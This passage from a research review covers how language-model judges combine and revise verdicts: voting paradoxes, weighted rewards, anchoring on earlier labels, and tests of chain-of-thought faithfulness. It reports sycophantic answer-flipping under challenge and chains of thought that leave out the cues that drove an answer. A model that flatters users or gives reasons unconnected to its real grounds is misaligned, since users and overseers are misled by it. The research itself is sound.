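|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If we count the votes on each condition separately, both conditions hold by two votes to one, so the post breaks the rule. But if we count the runs' final verdicts, the post is allowed two to one, even though no run contains a logical error.

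Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, describe the same pattern, which they call the doctrinal paradox, in a court of three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant breached it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the two methods premise-driven and conclusion-driven, and give a starker example in which the conclusion requires three conditions. If each of three people rejects a different condition, each condition still has majority support, but all three people reject the conclusion. A moderation system that voted on each condition separately could likewise remove a post that every run had cleared.

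The two methods can keep giving different verdicts no matter how many runs one samples. Suppose each run finds each of two conditions met with probability $p$, independently of the other condition. Voting by condition then gives a violation when $p$ exceeds 0.5, but voting by verdict does so only when $p^2$ exceeds 0.5, which requires a $p$ above 0.71, or above 0.79 with three conditions. The difference between the methods disappears if the runs that find one condition met also find the others met.

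List and Pettit prove that changing the voting threshold can't solve the problem in general. They ask for a procedure that works for any combination of consistent individual judgements, treats all individuals alike and treats all propositions alike. No such procedure always produces a collective set of judgements that is complete, is consistent and includes everything that follows from it. A group has to give up one of these demands, and several of the ways out that they discuss have counterparts for a language model:

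- Give priority to the conditions and derive the verdict from them. This is voting by condition.
- Let one member decide everything. Using a single run does this, and the result is coherent but as noisy as any other single run.
- Accept only propositions with a large enough majority. With two conditions and a verdict, the majority must exceed two-thirds. The three runs above then settle nothing, and a platform could send the post to a person.

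Kornhauser and Sager (1993) argue in *The One and the Many* that neither way of voting is always better. They recommend that the judges hold a separate vote on the method after considering factors such as whether the issues are independent, how serious the outcome is and whether the outcome or the reasons matter more. A platform can make that choice once, in advance. Voting by condition ensures that the reasons given to the user support the decision. Voting by verdict produces fewer removals when a violation requires every condition to be met, which may be preferable if wrongful removal is the more serious error.

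In their later article, Kornhauser and Sager describe a case in which the reasons should not count. Three friends are choosing a restaurant, and two of them want the bistro, one for its food and the other because it is close. A majority cares most about food, and a majority thinks the rival restaurant has better food, but Kornhauser and Sager think the friends should clearly go to the bistro. Following the majority's choice treats the friends as equals and roughly maximises their welfare. Neither justification applies to several runs of one model, because no run has an interest in the result. The case for counting final verdicts therefore depends on whether doing so leads to fewer or less serious errors.

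### Naming the parts of an event

When the final verdict is holistic, the list may influence it even if the marks are uninformative. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of a description and not of the event itself. If $s(A)$ is the support that someone finds for hypothesis $A$, the judged probability of $A$ against an alternative $B$ is

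$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Spelling out the parts of $A$ tends to increase its support. If $A$ consists of the mutually exclusive possibilities $A_1$ and $A_2$, then

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2).$$

On average, people give death from "natural causes" a lower probability than the total they assign to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. The named causes bring to mind cases that the general phrase doesn't.

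In moderation, suppose the support for "this post breaks a rule" is 2 and the support for "this post is fine" is 3. The probability of a violation is then 2/5, or 40%. If the prompt instead names insults, threats and harassment, with supports of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, the support for a violation rises to 3 and the probability to 50%. Also naming the innocent readings, such as a joke, a quotation or a fair criticism, would lower the probability again.

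It is only a hypothesis that language-model judges behave like this. Lee and colleagues' question lists made Gemini favour refusals, which fits the hypothesis, but the way they selected questions or counted votes could also explain the result. The theory also applies only to parts that exclude each other, whereas one post can be both an insult and a threat. A direct test would ask a model for the probability that a post "breaks any rule" and, in a separate call, for the probability that it "contains an insult, a threat, harassment or any other violation", without having it mark individual items in either call. If the second probability were consistently higher on harmless posts, that would mean listing violations biases a judge even before it assesses them individually.

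### The case for simple sums

A fixed formula applies the same weights every time, and Robyn Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that it is often better than a final verdict that takes everything into account. He compared experts' overall predictions, for instance of how graduate students would perform, with weighted sums of the same information. The sums were generally more accurate, even with equal weights instead of fitted ones. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant facts but poor at combining them.

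This suggests that the model should mark the items and a line of code should add up the marks. But Dawes's argument requires each fact to point in a consistent direction, so that more of it never counts the other way. Moral reasons don't always meet this condition. A promise to keep quiet normally counts against telling, but it may count for nothing if it was meant to conceal a fraud.

No weighted sum can capture certain interactions between items. Suppose a chatbot should refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. Let $d = 1$ if the request is dangerous and $r = 1$ if the chatbot refuses, with both 0 otherwise. A reply is wrong when exactly one of these is 1. Suppose a rule flags a reply as wrong when $w_d d + w_r r \ge t$. To flag both kinds of wrong reply, $w_d$ and $w_r$ must each be at least $t$. Answering a harmless request gives a sum of 0 and must not be flagged, so $t$ must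 be positive. But then a correct refusal has a sum of at least $2t$, so the rule flags it too. A rule that flags sums at or below $t$ fails for the same reason.

The usual remedy is to add an item for the combination, such as "refuses a harmless request", so that a sum can give the right answer. But it is hard to know which combinations to add, since ten items already make 45 pairs. Dawes's comparisons also had outcomes to test the formula against. For a moral verdict there may be only a crowd's label, and a formula fitted to that label will reproduce the crowd's weights whether or not they are defensible.

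### Fitted weights in chatbot training

OpenAI used a weighted sum of this kind to train chatbots. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions about a reply, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. They had observed that language models classify such specific points more accurately than they rate a reply against a long policy. A grading model estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition was true, and the reward for a reply $c$ to a prompt $p$ was

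$$R(p,c) = R_{\text{help}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ is the score from an existing model of helpfulness.

The researchers didn't choose the weights by hand for their main experiments. The policy determined which of two replies was better, and the fitting procedure looked for weights that put the better reply ahead by at least one point. It minimised the average of

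$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R(p, c_{\text{worse}}) - R(p, c_{\text{better}})\bigr).$$

With about 20 features for each type of request, this took minutes on a laptop, and roughly 300 prompts per category were enough.

To handle interactions, Mu and colleagues also used different features for requests the chatbot should refuse and those it should answer, so a refusal could count for one reply and against another. They also added features for whole classes of reply, such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". They calculated the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of its propositions, then rescaled the results so that the classes summed to 1. Multiplying treats the propositions as independent, so the class probability can be wrong when one misreading affects several of them.

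The largest grader answered 93.6% of the individual questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would answer ten questions all correctly only about half the time, so a rule that requires every condition to be met would be unreliable. A weighted sum of probabilities is more robust because one doubtful answer changes the total only slightly.

In a human evaluation, the chatbot trained with these rewards avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and needless refusals in 97.0%. A chatbot trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. The result supports the system as a whole but not the weighted sum itself, because the researchers did not test it against a holistic language-model judge applying the same policy.

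When an item's weight is visible, researchers can adjust it to change how a trained model behaves. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 items and used 89 of them in their experiments. They fitted the initial weights to a language model's rankings of replies, then changed selected weights by hand and trained models on the replies that scored highest. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful and also more harmful.

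The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. A holistic judge might do the same without anyone noticing. Gaebler and colleagues replaced that reward with a penalty, and the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. Their items also follow Dawes's condition. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so they scored the two faults separately instead of on one scale, where the best answer would lie in the middle.

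### A hate-speech scale built from survey items

Weighted sums don't account for some judges being stricter than others. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, built a scale that adjusts for strictness. They recruited 11,143 people in the United States to rate 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit on ten survey items. The score runs from support for a group, through neutral remarks, to calls for genocide.

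The score comes from a Rasch model, a method originally developed for educational tests. It describes the odds that rater $j$ gives comment $n$ the label $k$ on item $i$ instead of the next label down:

$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k .$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the comment's hatefulness, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score highly on the item, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step between the two labels. A larger $\alpha_j$ makes high labels less likely. Take a comment with $\theta = 1$, an item with $\delta = 0.5$ and a step with $\tau = 0$. When choosing between the two adjacent labels, a rater with $\alpha = 1$ picks the higher one 38% of the time and a rater with $\alpha = -1$ picks it 82% of the time. The model can attribute this difference to the raters' severity and still give the comment one score.

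Kennedy and colleagues then trained a language model to predict the scores of comments. When the model predicted the items and the formula combined them, the results correlated at 0.843 with the reference scores, compared with 0.839 when the model predicted the score directly. The difference is tiny, even though the itemised method had an advantage. The same formula had produced the reference scores from people's answers to the same items. The main benefit of predicting the items is that they help explain each score.

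The method could also help compare language-model judges, which differ in how readily they flag a post. It would treat each model, or each wording of a prompt, as a rater with its own severity, but it can't show which severity is right.

### Holistic, itemised and hybrid scores compared

Studies published in 2026 compared ways of combining the same kinds of judgement. None used moral dilemmas or hateful posts.

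*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) comes closest to isolating the aggregation rule. An LLM judge scored travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. The researchers rewrote each plan in 55 ways that kept its content, for example by changing the order in which it discussed the travellers, and measured how much the score varied. The table shows the variance for Gemini 3 Flash on medium- and high-quality plans. The model ran at temperature 0 and gave unchanged plans identical scores.

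| Method | 2 travellers | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Rubric with fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Yes-or-no checklist | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.22 |
| Score per traveller, judge's weights | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Score per traveller, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Holistic scoring was the steadiest method for two travellers but one of the least steady for eight. The checklist did badly throughout, perhaps because a small change in wording can turn a yes into a no and shift the total by a whole item.

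The last two rows use the same scores for each traveller and differ only in the weights. With eight travellers, letting the judge choose the weights raised the variance from 0.72 to 0.96, so the total changed for reasons unrelated to how well the judge thought the plan served each person. Zheng and colleagues focus on this drift in the weights, but by their own calculation it explains only 2% to 7% of the variance in scores. Equal weights also dilute an error in any one traveller's score, which may account for part of the difference between the two rows. Most of the instability came from the individual scores, so fixing the weights can't remove it.

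*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared holistic scoring guided by a checklist with a simple count of the checklist answers. Three judges rated 16 chatbots on 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, each with about 13 yes-or-no items. For the holistic score, the judge read the items as guidance and gave one score from 1 to 10. For the count, it answered every item and the program calculated the share of yes answers. The two judges that disagreed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 chatbots with holistic scores, but to 14 with counted items. After the researchers removed about a third of the items as uninformative or unreliable, all three judges produced the same ranking.

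This is good evidence that counting makes a ranking depend less on the choice of judge, but not that the ranking is accurate, because all the judges could share an error built into the list. The filtering also partly explains the perfect agreement, since it used verdicts from the same judges on the same chatbots. And because the ranking averages over a thousand conversations, a moderator deciding one case should expect far more disagreement than the rankings suggest. On single items, the three judges were unanimous 87.6% of the time before filtering and 83.8% after it.

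*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately judges chose the better of two replies to questions about mathematics, code, reasoning and academic subjects. In the itemised method, the judge compared the criteria in pairs, rating how much more important one was than the other, and a program derived the weights from these ratings. If the judge rated accuracy twice as important as clarity, and clarity twice as important as style, it should also have rated accuracy about four times as important as style. The consistency ratio, $CR$, measures how far the ratings depart from this kind of consistency.

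Their hybrid, DualJudge, mixes the itemised score with a direct one:

$$S = \alpha S_{\text{items}} + (1-\alpha)S_{\text{direct}}, \qquad \alpha = e^{-7\,CR}.$$

The itemised score gets all the weight when the comparisons are perfectly consistent, and about half when the ratio is 0.1. The table shows percentage accuracy on 620 pairs, using scores from 1 to 10 and the ordinary-weight version of the hybrid.

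| Judge | Direct | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.83 | 76.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.81 | 82.10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.70 | 84.07 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.38 | 87.19 |

The hybrid helped the judges with low direct scores but not the best judge. The last row shows a loss of 0.19 points, about one pair in 620, though He and colleagues describe it as a gain. They suggest that a capable model weighs the criteria well on its own.

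The hybrid may also do better because it breaks ties. Two replies can easily get the same whole-number score, and He and colleagues show an example in which direct scoring gives a tie and the weighted criteria put one reply ahead. This advantage, like that of the mean in Wang and colleagues' tests, may not carry over to yes-or-no verdicts on single posts.

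## Asking the model to judge again

In the last stage, the model judges the same text again, usually in the hope of catching mistakes. A second request gives the model more time to think, but it may also show the model its earlier verdict, suggest that this verdict was wrong or add new information. Any of these can change the answer.

### Four ways to ask again

Suppose a model has found the narrator of the invoice text at fault.

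| Design | Example request | Earlier verdict visible? | Hint of error? | New material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh repeat | The original prompt in a new conversation | No | No | No |
| Review | "Please judge the case again." | Yes | Slight | No |
| Review after a critique or list | "List what your verdict overlooked, then judge again." | Usually | Often | The critique or list |
| Challenge | "Are you sure?" | Yes | Yes | Only if the challenger adds an argument or an answer |

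Asking the same question again in a new conversation measures only how much the verdict varies by chance. Asking the model to review its verdict hints slightly that the verdict was wrong, because people seldom repeat a question when they are happy with the answer. A critique the model writes itself contains no facts beyond those in the text, although it may mention one that the first verdict ignored. A critique from a person can add a new fact or rule.

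When there are only two labels, a challenge also implies the other answer. If the model has called a post hateful and the user replies that this is wrong, only "not hateful" is left. With five fault labels, the model would still have four to choose from.

Whether a second look pays off depends on how accurate the first verdicts were. Let $a$ be their accuracy, $q_w$ the share of wrong verdicts that the second look corrects and $q_r$ the share of right verdicts that it breaks. Accuracy changes by

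$$\Delta Acc = (1-a)\,q_w - a\,q_r ,$$

which is positive only if $q_w/q_r > a/(1-a)$. A judge that is right 80% of the time must correct its wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate at which it breaks its right ones. At 95%, the ratio is 19. If a judge with two labels simply reverses a random share $q$ of its verdicts, accuracy changes by $q(1-2a)$, so it falls when most first verdicts were right and rises when most were wrong. A gain on a set of very hard texts is therefore weak evidence that the judge found its mistakes.

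### The pull of a visible verdict

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how an earlier score affects a new one. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts, such as summaries and code reviews, from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more meant acceptance. One prompt gave no history. A second presented the text as a revision, and a third added an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers chose the earlier score at random from values below 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

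Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell by an average of 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's ratings fell by an average of 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed.

Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring, the pull of a judgement towards a number seen beforehand. But when they examined GPT-4.1's token probabilities, the presence of a low score mattered much more than its exact value. The judge may instead have become stricter because the history showed that an earlier attempt had failed. The experiment included no earlier scores above 4, which would help to separate the two explanations.

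The team also used company data that people had sorted into categories. A wrong earlier label blocked 48% of the corrections that the judge would otherwise have made, and it turned 10.18% of correct judgements into errors. In the rating experiment, neither a chain of thought nor an instruction to disregard the history reduced the overall effect, but the instruction improved accuracy on the company data.

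Verdicts on other cases have a similar effect. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models approve or deny refunds and other claims under written policies. Each prompt included three past cases with their recorded decisions. The researchers chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some runs and denied in others.

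One customer wanted a refund for a game because an update had removed its advertised co-op mode. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six runs when the past cases it was given were labeled "deny", and in all six when the same cases were labeled "approve". Across 65 requests under nine paraphrased public policies, switching the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 41.7 points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Even on the 45 requests that Luna decided the same way every time without past cases, the labels changed approval by 27.2 points.

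The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers hid the recorded decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 points lower with past cases that deserved approval than with ones that deserved denial. This may be because the new request looked weaker beside the deserving cases.

Turning on DeepSeek's thinking mode reduced the labels' effect but did not remove it. On 34 requests under invented policies, the effect fell from 55.1 points to 37.5. Thinking also made DeepSeek stricter in general, lowering its approval rate without past cases from 54.4% to 25.0%, so part of the reduction may come from that added strictness.

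The pull was much stronger when the past cases closely resembled the request. Labels on near-copies of the request moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 42.7 points, compared with 9.0 points for labels on near-copies of another request under the same policy. The pull could be at least as strong when a judge reviews its own verdict, since that verdict is a label on the identical text. This is an extrapolation, because Yao and colleagues never showed a model its own earlier verdict on the same request, and the two sets of past cases differed in more than similarity.

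They tried to fix this by having a model judge each past case again, from its facts alone, before another model call used it. To test the fix, they flipped a quarter of the stored labels at random. They had aimed to cut the effect of the displayed labels by 70%, but the four versions of the fix cut it by only 31% to 50%, and none of these reductions was clearly different from zero.

That measure also counted the checking model's own mistakes. In an additional analysis, the researchers measured only how far decisions moved in the direction of the flipped labels:

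| How past cases appeared | Random flips (points) | Flips in the most easily retrieved cases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| With stored labels | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| With labels decided afresh | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| Without labels | 2.9 | 16.7 |

Fresh decisions removed most of the influence of the wrong labels, though this was not the planned test. Hiding the labels worked about as well when the errors were random. A judge reviewing its own work could likewise decide the case again without seeing its first verdict, then compare the two. A platform could send disagreements to a person, but some would be noise, since repeating the call with unaltered labels changed 14.7% of decisions in this experiment.

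### Challenges that add no evidence

Challenging a model's verdict pushes the model to change it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Ask Again, Then Fail*, that this takes little pressure. After ChatGPT answered a question correctly, they asked "Are you sure?", disagreed and told it to think again, or suggested a wrong answer.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, asking ChatGPT "Are you sure?" lowered its accuracy from 66.7% to 22.0%, because it abandoned two-thirds of its correct answers. The drop was almost as large at temperature 0, so sampling noise doesn't explain it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, ChatGPT stuck to its answers less on moral scenarios than on subjects such as high school government.

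Xie and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so every change they counted turned a right answer into a wrong one. If ChatGPT had changed its wrong answers at the same rate, it would have regained about 22 of the 45 points it lost, because changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question makes it right. The net loss would then have been about half the published figure.

Newer tests have often kept this one-sided design. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven frontier models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered an MMLU question correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Longer arguments were no more persuasive on average. When the prompt attributed the argument to the model itself, every model flipped more often, by an average of 7.1 points. This is a reason to be cautious about self-critique, where the model does write the objections itself.

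Reasoning models appear somewhat steadier. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that eight of nine were significantly better than ordinary models at keeping their correct answers, but the standardised differences were small (0.12 to 0.40). *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that even when a reasoning model switches to a wrong answer, its written reasoning may still contain the right one.

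A model that never changes its answers would get a perfect score on any test that challenges only correct ones. *Certainty robustness* (2026) proposes a better goal, a balance between keeping answers and revising them. Measuring that balance requires challenging wrong answers too.

### When outside information helps

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, counted flips in both directions, using short factual questions and mostly small open models. After the model's first answer, the user asked again, agreed, said the answer was wrong, or supplied a right or wrong answer.

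Telling the model only that its answer was wrong made some correct answers wrong and corrected almost no errors. Asking again or agreeing with the answer also corrected very few. Giving the model the correct answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did, but giving it a plausible wrong answer made many correct answers wrong.

Tran then took 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept after one repeated request. Further requests in the same conversation fixed two of them, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. This test was bound to make repeated requests look ineffective, because it used only errors that remained after one such request, and the standard wording told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong.

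Giving Qwen the option to abstain corrected no errors either, but Qwen abstained on 94% of the persistent errors and on 62% of the answers that had stayed correct. Abstentions might therefore help to pick out cases for human review, though they would also flag many correct answers. The model's confidence after a second request was less helpful for this. Its stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was flat or rising, while the probability it assigned to its own wording often rose.

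In tests on four models, adding one retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors. A sentence without the answer corrected at most 12% on the main measure, and it led the models to change up to 70% of their correct answers to wrong ones.

These results apply only partly to moral and content verdicts. A model that doesn't know a fact can't find it by thinking again, but the facts needed to judge a quarrel may all be in the text, so a critique the model writes itself could help by drawing its attention to one of them. Outside information can also justify changing a moral verdict without stating the new verdict, for example if it shows that the narrator warned Joanne before speaking to the manager. But if a critique gives the correct label, the test shows only whether the model accepts correction.

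The term "moral self-correction" can be misleading. In Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, it means adding an instruction, such as to avoid stereotypes, before the model has given any verdict to correct. The study tested older models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters on questions about social bias. Models with at least 3.8 billion parameters gave less biased answers with the instruction, and more specific instructions generally helped more. The most specific was to answer with the pronoun "they", which counted as the fair answer on the test.

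The researchers also tried asking for a biased answer. The 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models then did worse on every task than they did with no instruction, which suggests that they were following the instruction whether it asked for a biased or an unbiased answer. The test couldn't reveal overcorrection, because every question had a neutral correct answer, such as "they" or "cannot be determined". A model that always gave the neutral answer would have scored perfectly. A prompt such as "check whether you were too harsh" could similarly produce more lenient verdicts whether or not the first ones were too harsh.

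### Self-critique on moral labels

The most direct evidence on moral verdicts comes from Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*. They compared ten prompts on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Three of their tasks had moral labels:

- **ETHICS:** short everyday scenarios that are either acceptable or unacceptable.
- **ETHICS-Contrast:** 200 pairs of such scenarios, in which a small edit either reverses the label or leaves it unchanged.
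- **Scruples:** dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole with five fault labels.

The self-correction prompt has the model give a verdict with a brief explanation, review its answer and "find mistakes", then give a new verdict based on that critique. The cycle runs up to three times but stops early if the verdict and the stated confidence settle. In the thought-experiment prompt, the model writes questions about the case, answers them, drafts three summaries and picks one before giving any verdict.

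The researchers compared these with two shorter methods. In few-shot reasoning, the prompt includes five solved examples with brief reasons. In plan-and-solve, the model plans and reasons in one call, then states its verdict in another. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes their plain prompt, where the model gives a confidence figure and a label without reasoning.

| Task | Model | Plain | Few-shot reasoning | Plan-and-solve | Self-correction | Thought experiment |
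|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | GPT-4.1 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 89.5 | 72.7 | 82.0 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 91.5 | 92.8 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.7 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 73.6 | 84.7 |
| Scruples | GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 56.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 27.4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.8 | 60.0 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 15.4 |
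| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49.3 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 44.0 | 39.4 |

Few-shot reasoning and plan-and-solve both beat self-correction and the thought experiment on all three tasks (p < 0.01 in each comparison). The significance tests combined results from the four models and used only cases that had a verdict under both prompts being compared.

On ETHICS, self-correction was also 5 to 21 points less accurate than the plain prompt. If Claude's first verdicts in the cycle were as accurate as its plain ones, reviewing them broke about 21 more per hundred than it fixed. This is only an inference, because Thomas and colleagues did not publish the first verdicts or count the flips within the cycle. It would not be surprising, since a judge that is right 94% of the time has to correct its errors at more than 15 times the rate at which it breaks correct verdicts to avoid losing accuracy.

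Telling a model to find mistakes also implies that there are some. In one scenario, edited so that someone puts sugar instead of shampoo in a woman's coffee, the self-correction prompt led the model to wrongly judge this unacceptable. The stopping rule may add to the problem because verdicts that change get questioned again. A model that reversed its verdict in each of three rounds would end with the opposite of its first verdict.

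Self-correction did better than the plain prompt in a few cases where that prompt had done badly. On Scruples, it raised Gemini's accuracy from 34.8% to 40.5% and, in a supplementary test, Llama 3.3 70B's from 23.1% to 46.6%. Random changes among five labels would not produce a gain as large as Llama's. The review may have helped Llama weigh the case, or it may just have moved Llama away from a label it used too often.

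The longer prompts used far more tokens than the plain prompt, which used 130 to 260 per ETHICS case. Self-correction used about 2,800 to 5,800. The thought experiment used an average of about 12,800 to 15,200, depending on the model, and up to 18,600 on Scruples.

Because two of the prompts needed more computation, the researchers tested them on fewer cases. They say they used 50 to 100 ETHICS cases for each, although their detailed counts list 100 to 200 for self-correction. They ran few-shot reasoning on 450 to 900. Its examples came from the same datasets as the test cases, which could have taught the models how those datasets assign labels, but plan-and-solve had no examples and still won. Each method had one fixed template, and each case ran once at temperature 0. The results are therefore evidence against this generic request to find mistakes, but they don't show whether a checklist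 or an independent checker would do better. On separate tests of refusing harmful requests, the longer prompts sometimes did better.

### A fair test of a second look

A fair test would give the same texts and first verdicts to several groups of model calls:

| Second request | First verdict visible? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt in a new conversation | No | Measures noise |
| Original prompt plus a critique or list | No | Adds the effect of the new material |
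| Neutral request to judge again | Yes | Adds the effect of seeing the verdict |
| Request to find mistakes | Yes | Adds a hint of error |
| Critique or list, then a neutral request | Yes | Combines the new material with the visible verdict |

The neutral request should say that the reviewer asks for every case to be judged twice, which weakens the hint that this verdict was wrong. If the first verdict is hidden, the critique should not reveal what it was. For example, the critique could say "The manager asked a direct question" instead of "The verdict ignored the manager's question", which reveals that the first verdict went against the narrator.

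The test should follow up right and wrong first verdicts alike and count fixes and breaks separately. Suppose 800 of 1,000 first verdicts are right and three of the groups give these invented results:

| Second request | Fixes | Breaks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt in a new conversation | 40 | 40 | 80% |
| Neutral request to judge again | 15 | 15 | 80% |
| Request to find mistakes | 90 | 150 | 74% |

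The neutral review flips fewer verdicts than noise alone does, as one would expect if seeing its earlier verdict makes the judge more likely to repeat it. The request to find mistakes produces 50 more fixes than the fresh repeat, so the judge corrects some errors, but it also produces 110 more breaks. A researcher who challenged only the 800 right verdicts would see the 150 breaks but none of the fixes.

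When a moral case has no agreed answer, researchers can still count how often verdicts flip towards blame and how often they flip away from it. If a request to find mistakes makes lenient verdicts harsher and harsh verdicts more lenient at similar rates, the model is probably reacting to the hint that its first verdict was wrong. A shift mainly in one direction could come from the critique or from the wording of the request. Showing the critique without the first verdict would help to tell which.

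## Whether the written reasons produced the verdict

Suppose a model judging the invoice text writes that breaking a promise is wrong, then finds the narrator at fault. The written reason may have produced the verdict. Or the broken promise may have settled the verdict while the model was reading, in which case the written reason is accurate but had no effect. Or something else, such as the blame label's position in the list, may have inclined the model towards blame, and it wrote a reason to fit. The text could be identical in all three cases, so a reader can't tell them apart without further tests.

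### Four tests

| Test | What the researcher does | What the result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Stops the chain partway and asks for the verdict | If the verdict is already final, the rest of the chain didn't produce it | Whether the chain states the real grounds |
| Alter a step | Inserts a mistake or an opposing argument | If the verdict follows the change, the model uses what it has written | Whether the model had a verdict before it wrote anything |
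| Plant a cue | Adds something irrelevant that favours one verdict | If the verdict follows the cue and the reasons never mention it, they omit a cause | What drives verdicts when there is no cue |
| Read the activations | Predicts the final verdict from the model's internal state before it reasons | If the prediction succeeds, the model already had a strong leaning | Whether reasoning could still have changed it |

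Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning written after the verdict is settled may still be faithful, and that reasoning may be unfaithful even when it influences the answer. To show that the written reasons leave out a cause, a researcher has to know one of the real causes, and can create one by planting a cue.

Two of these tests became well known in 2023. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought after each sentence to see when the answer stopped changing. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues planted misleading features in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers followed these features, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought. The models of that period are now obsolete, but researchers still use both methods.

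### When the answer stops changing

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, at successive points in each chain of thought and made them answer immediately. They also trained a probe to predict the final answer from the activations up to each point, and used another model to check whether the partial text had reached an answer.

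On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the forced answers and the probe were highly accurate from the start, long before the reader could identify an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began much lower and improved as the reasoning progressed. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's rate of improvement differed from the reader's by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat behind its internal state even on hard questions.

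Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident in its answer but does not reveal this. A model that was confident but still checking its answer would look the same. Any such checks seem to have achieved little on the easier questions, because stopping once the probe was confident used up to 80% fewer tokens with similar accuracy.

Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in reasoning chains where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. This supports the view that re-checking a forum dilemma is a sign of real uncertainty. However, results were inconsistent on whether the shift happened at the same point as the backtracking.

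Getting the same answer with and without reasoning is also poor evidence that the written reasoning is unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers mostly stayed the same when the model's initial belief was strong, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely when that belief was weak.

### Reading a moral verdict before the reasoning

One moral task in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) was to decide whether an everyday social interaction is acceptable. The researchers trained a probe on five small models' activations at the last token before the reasoning began, to predict the verdict the model would give after reasoning.

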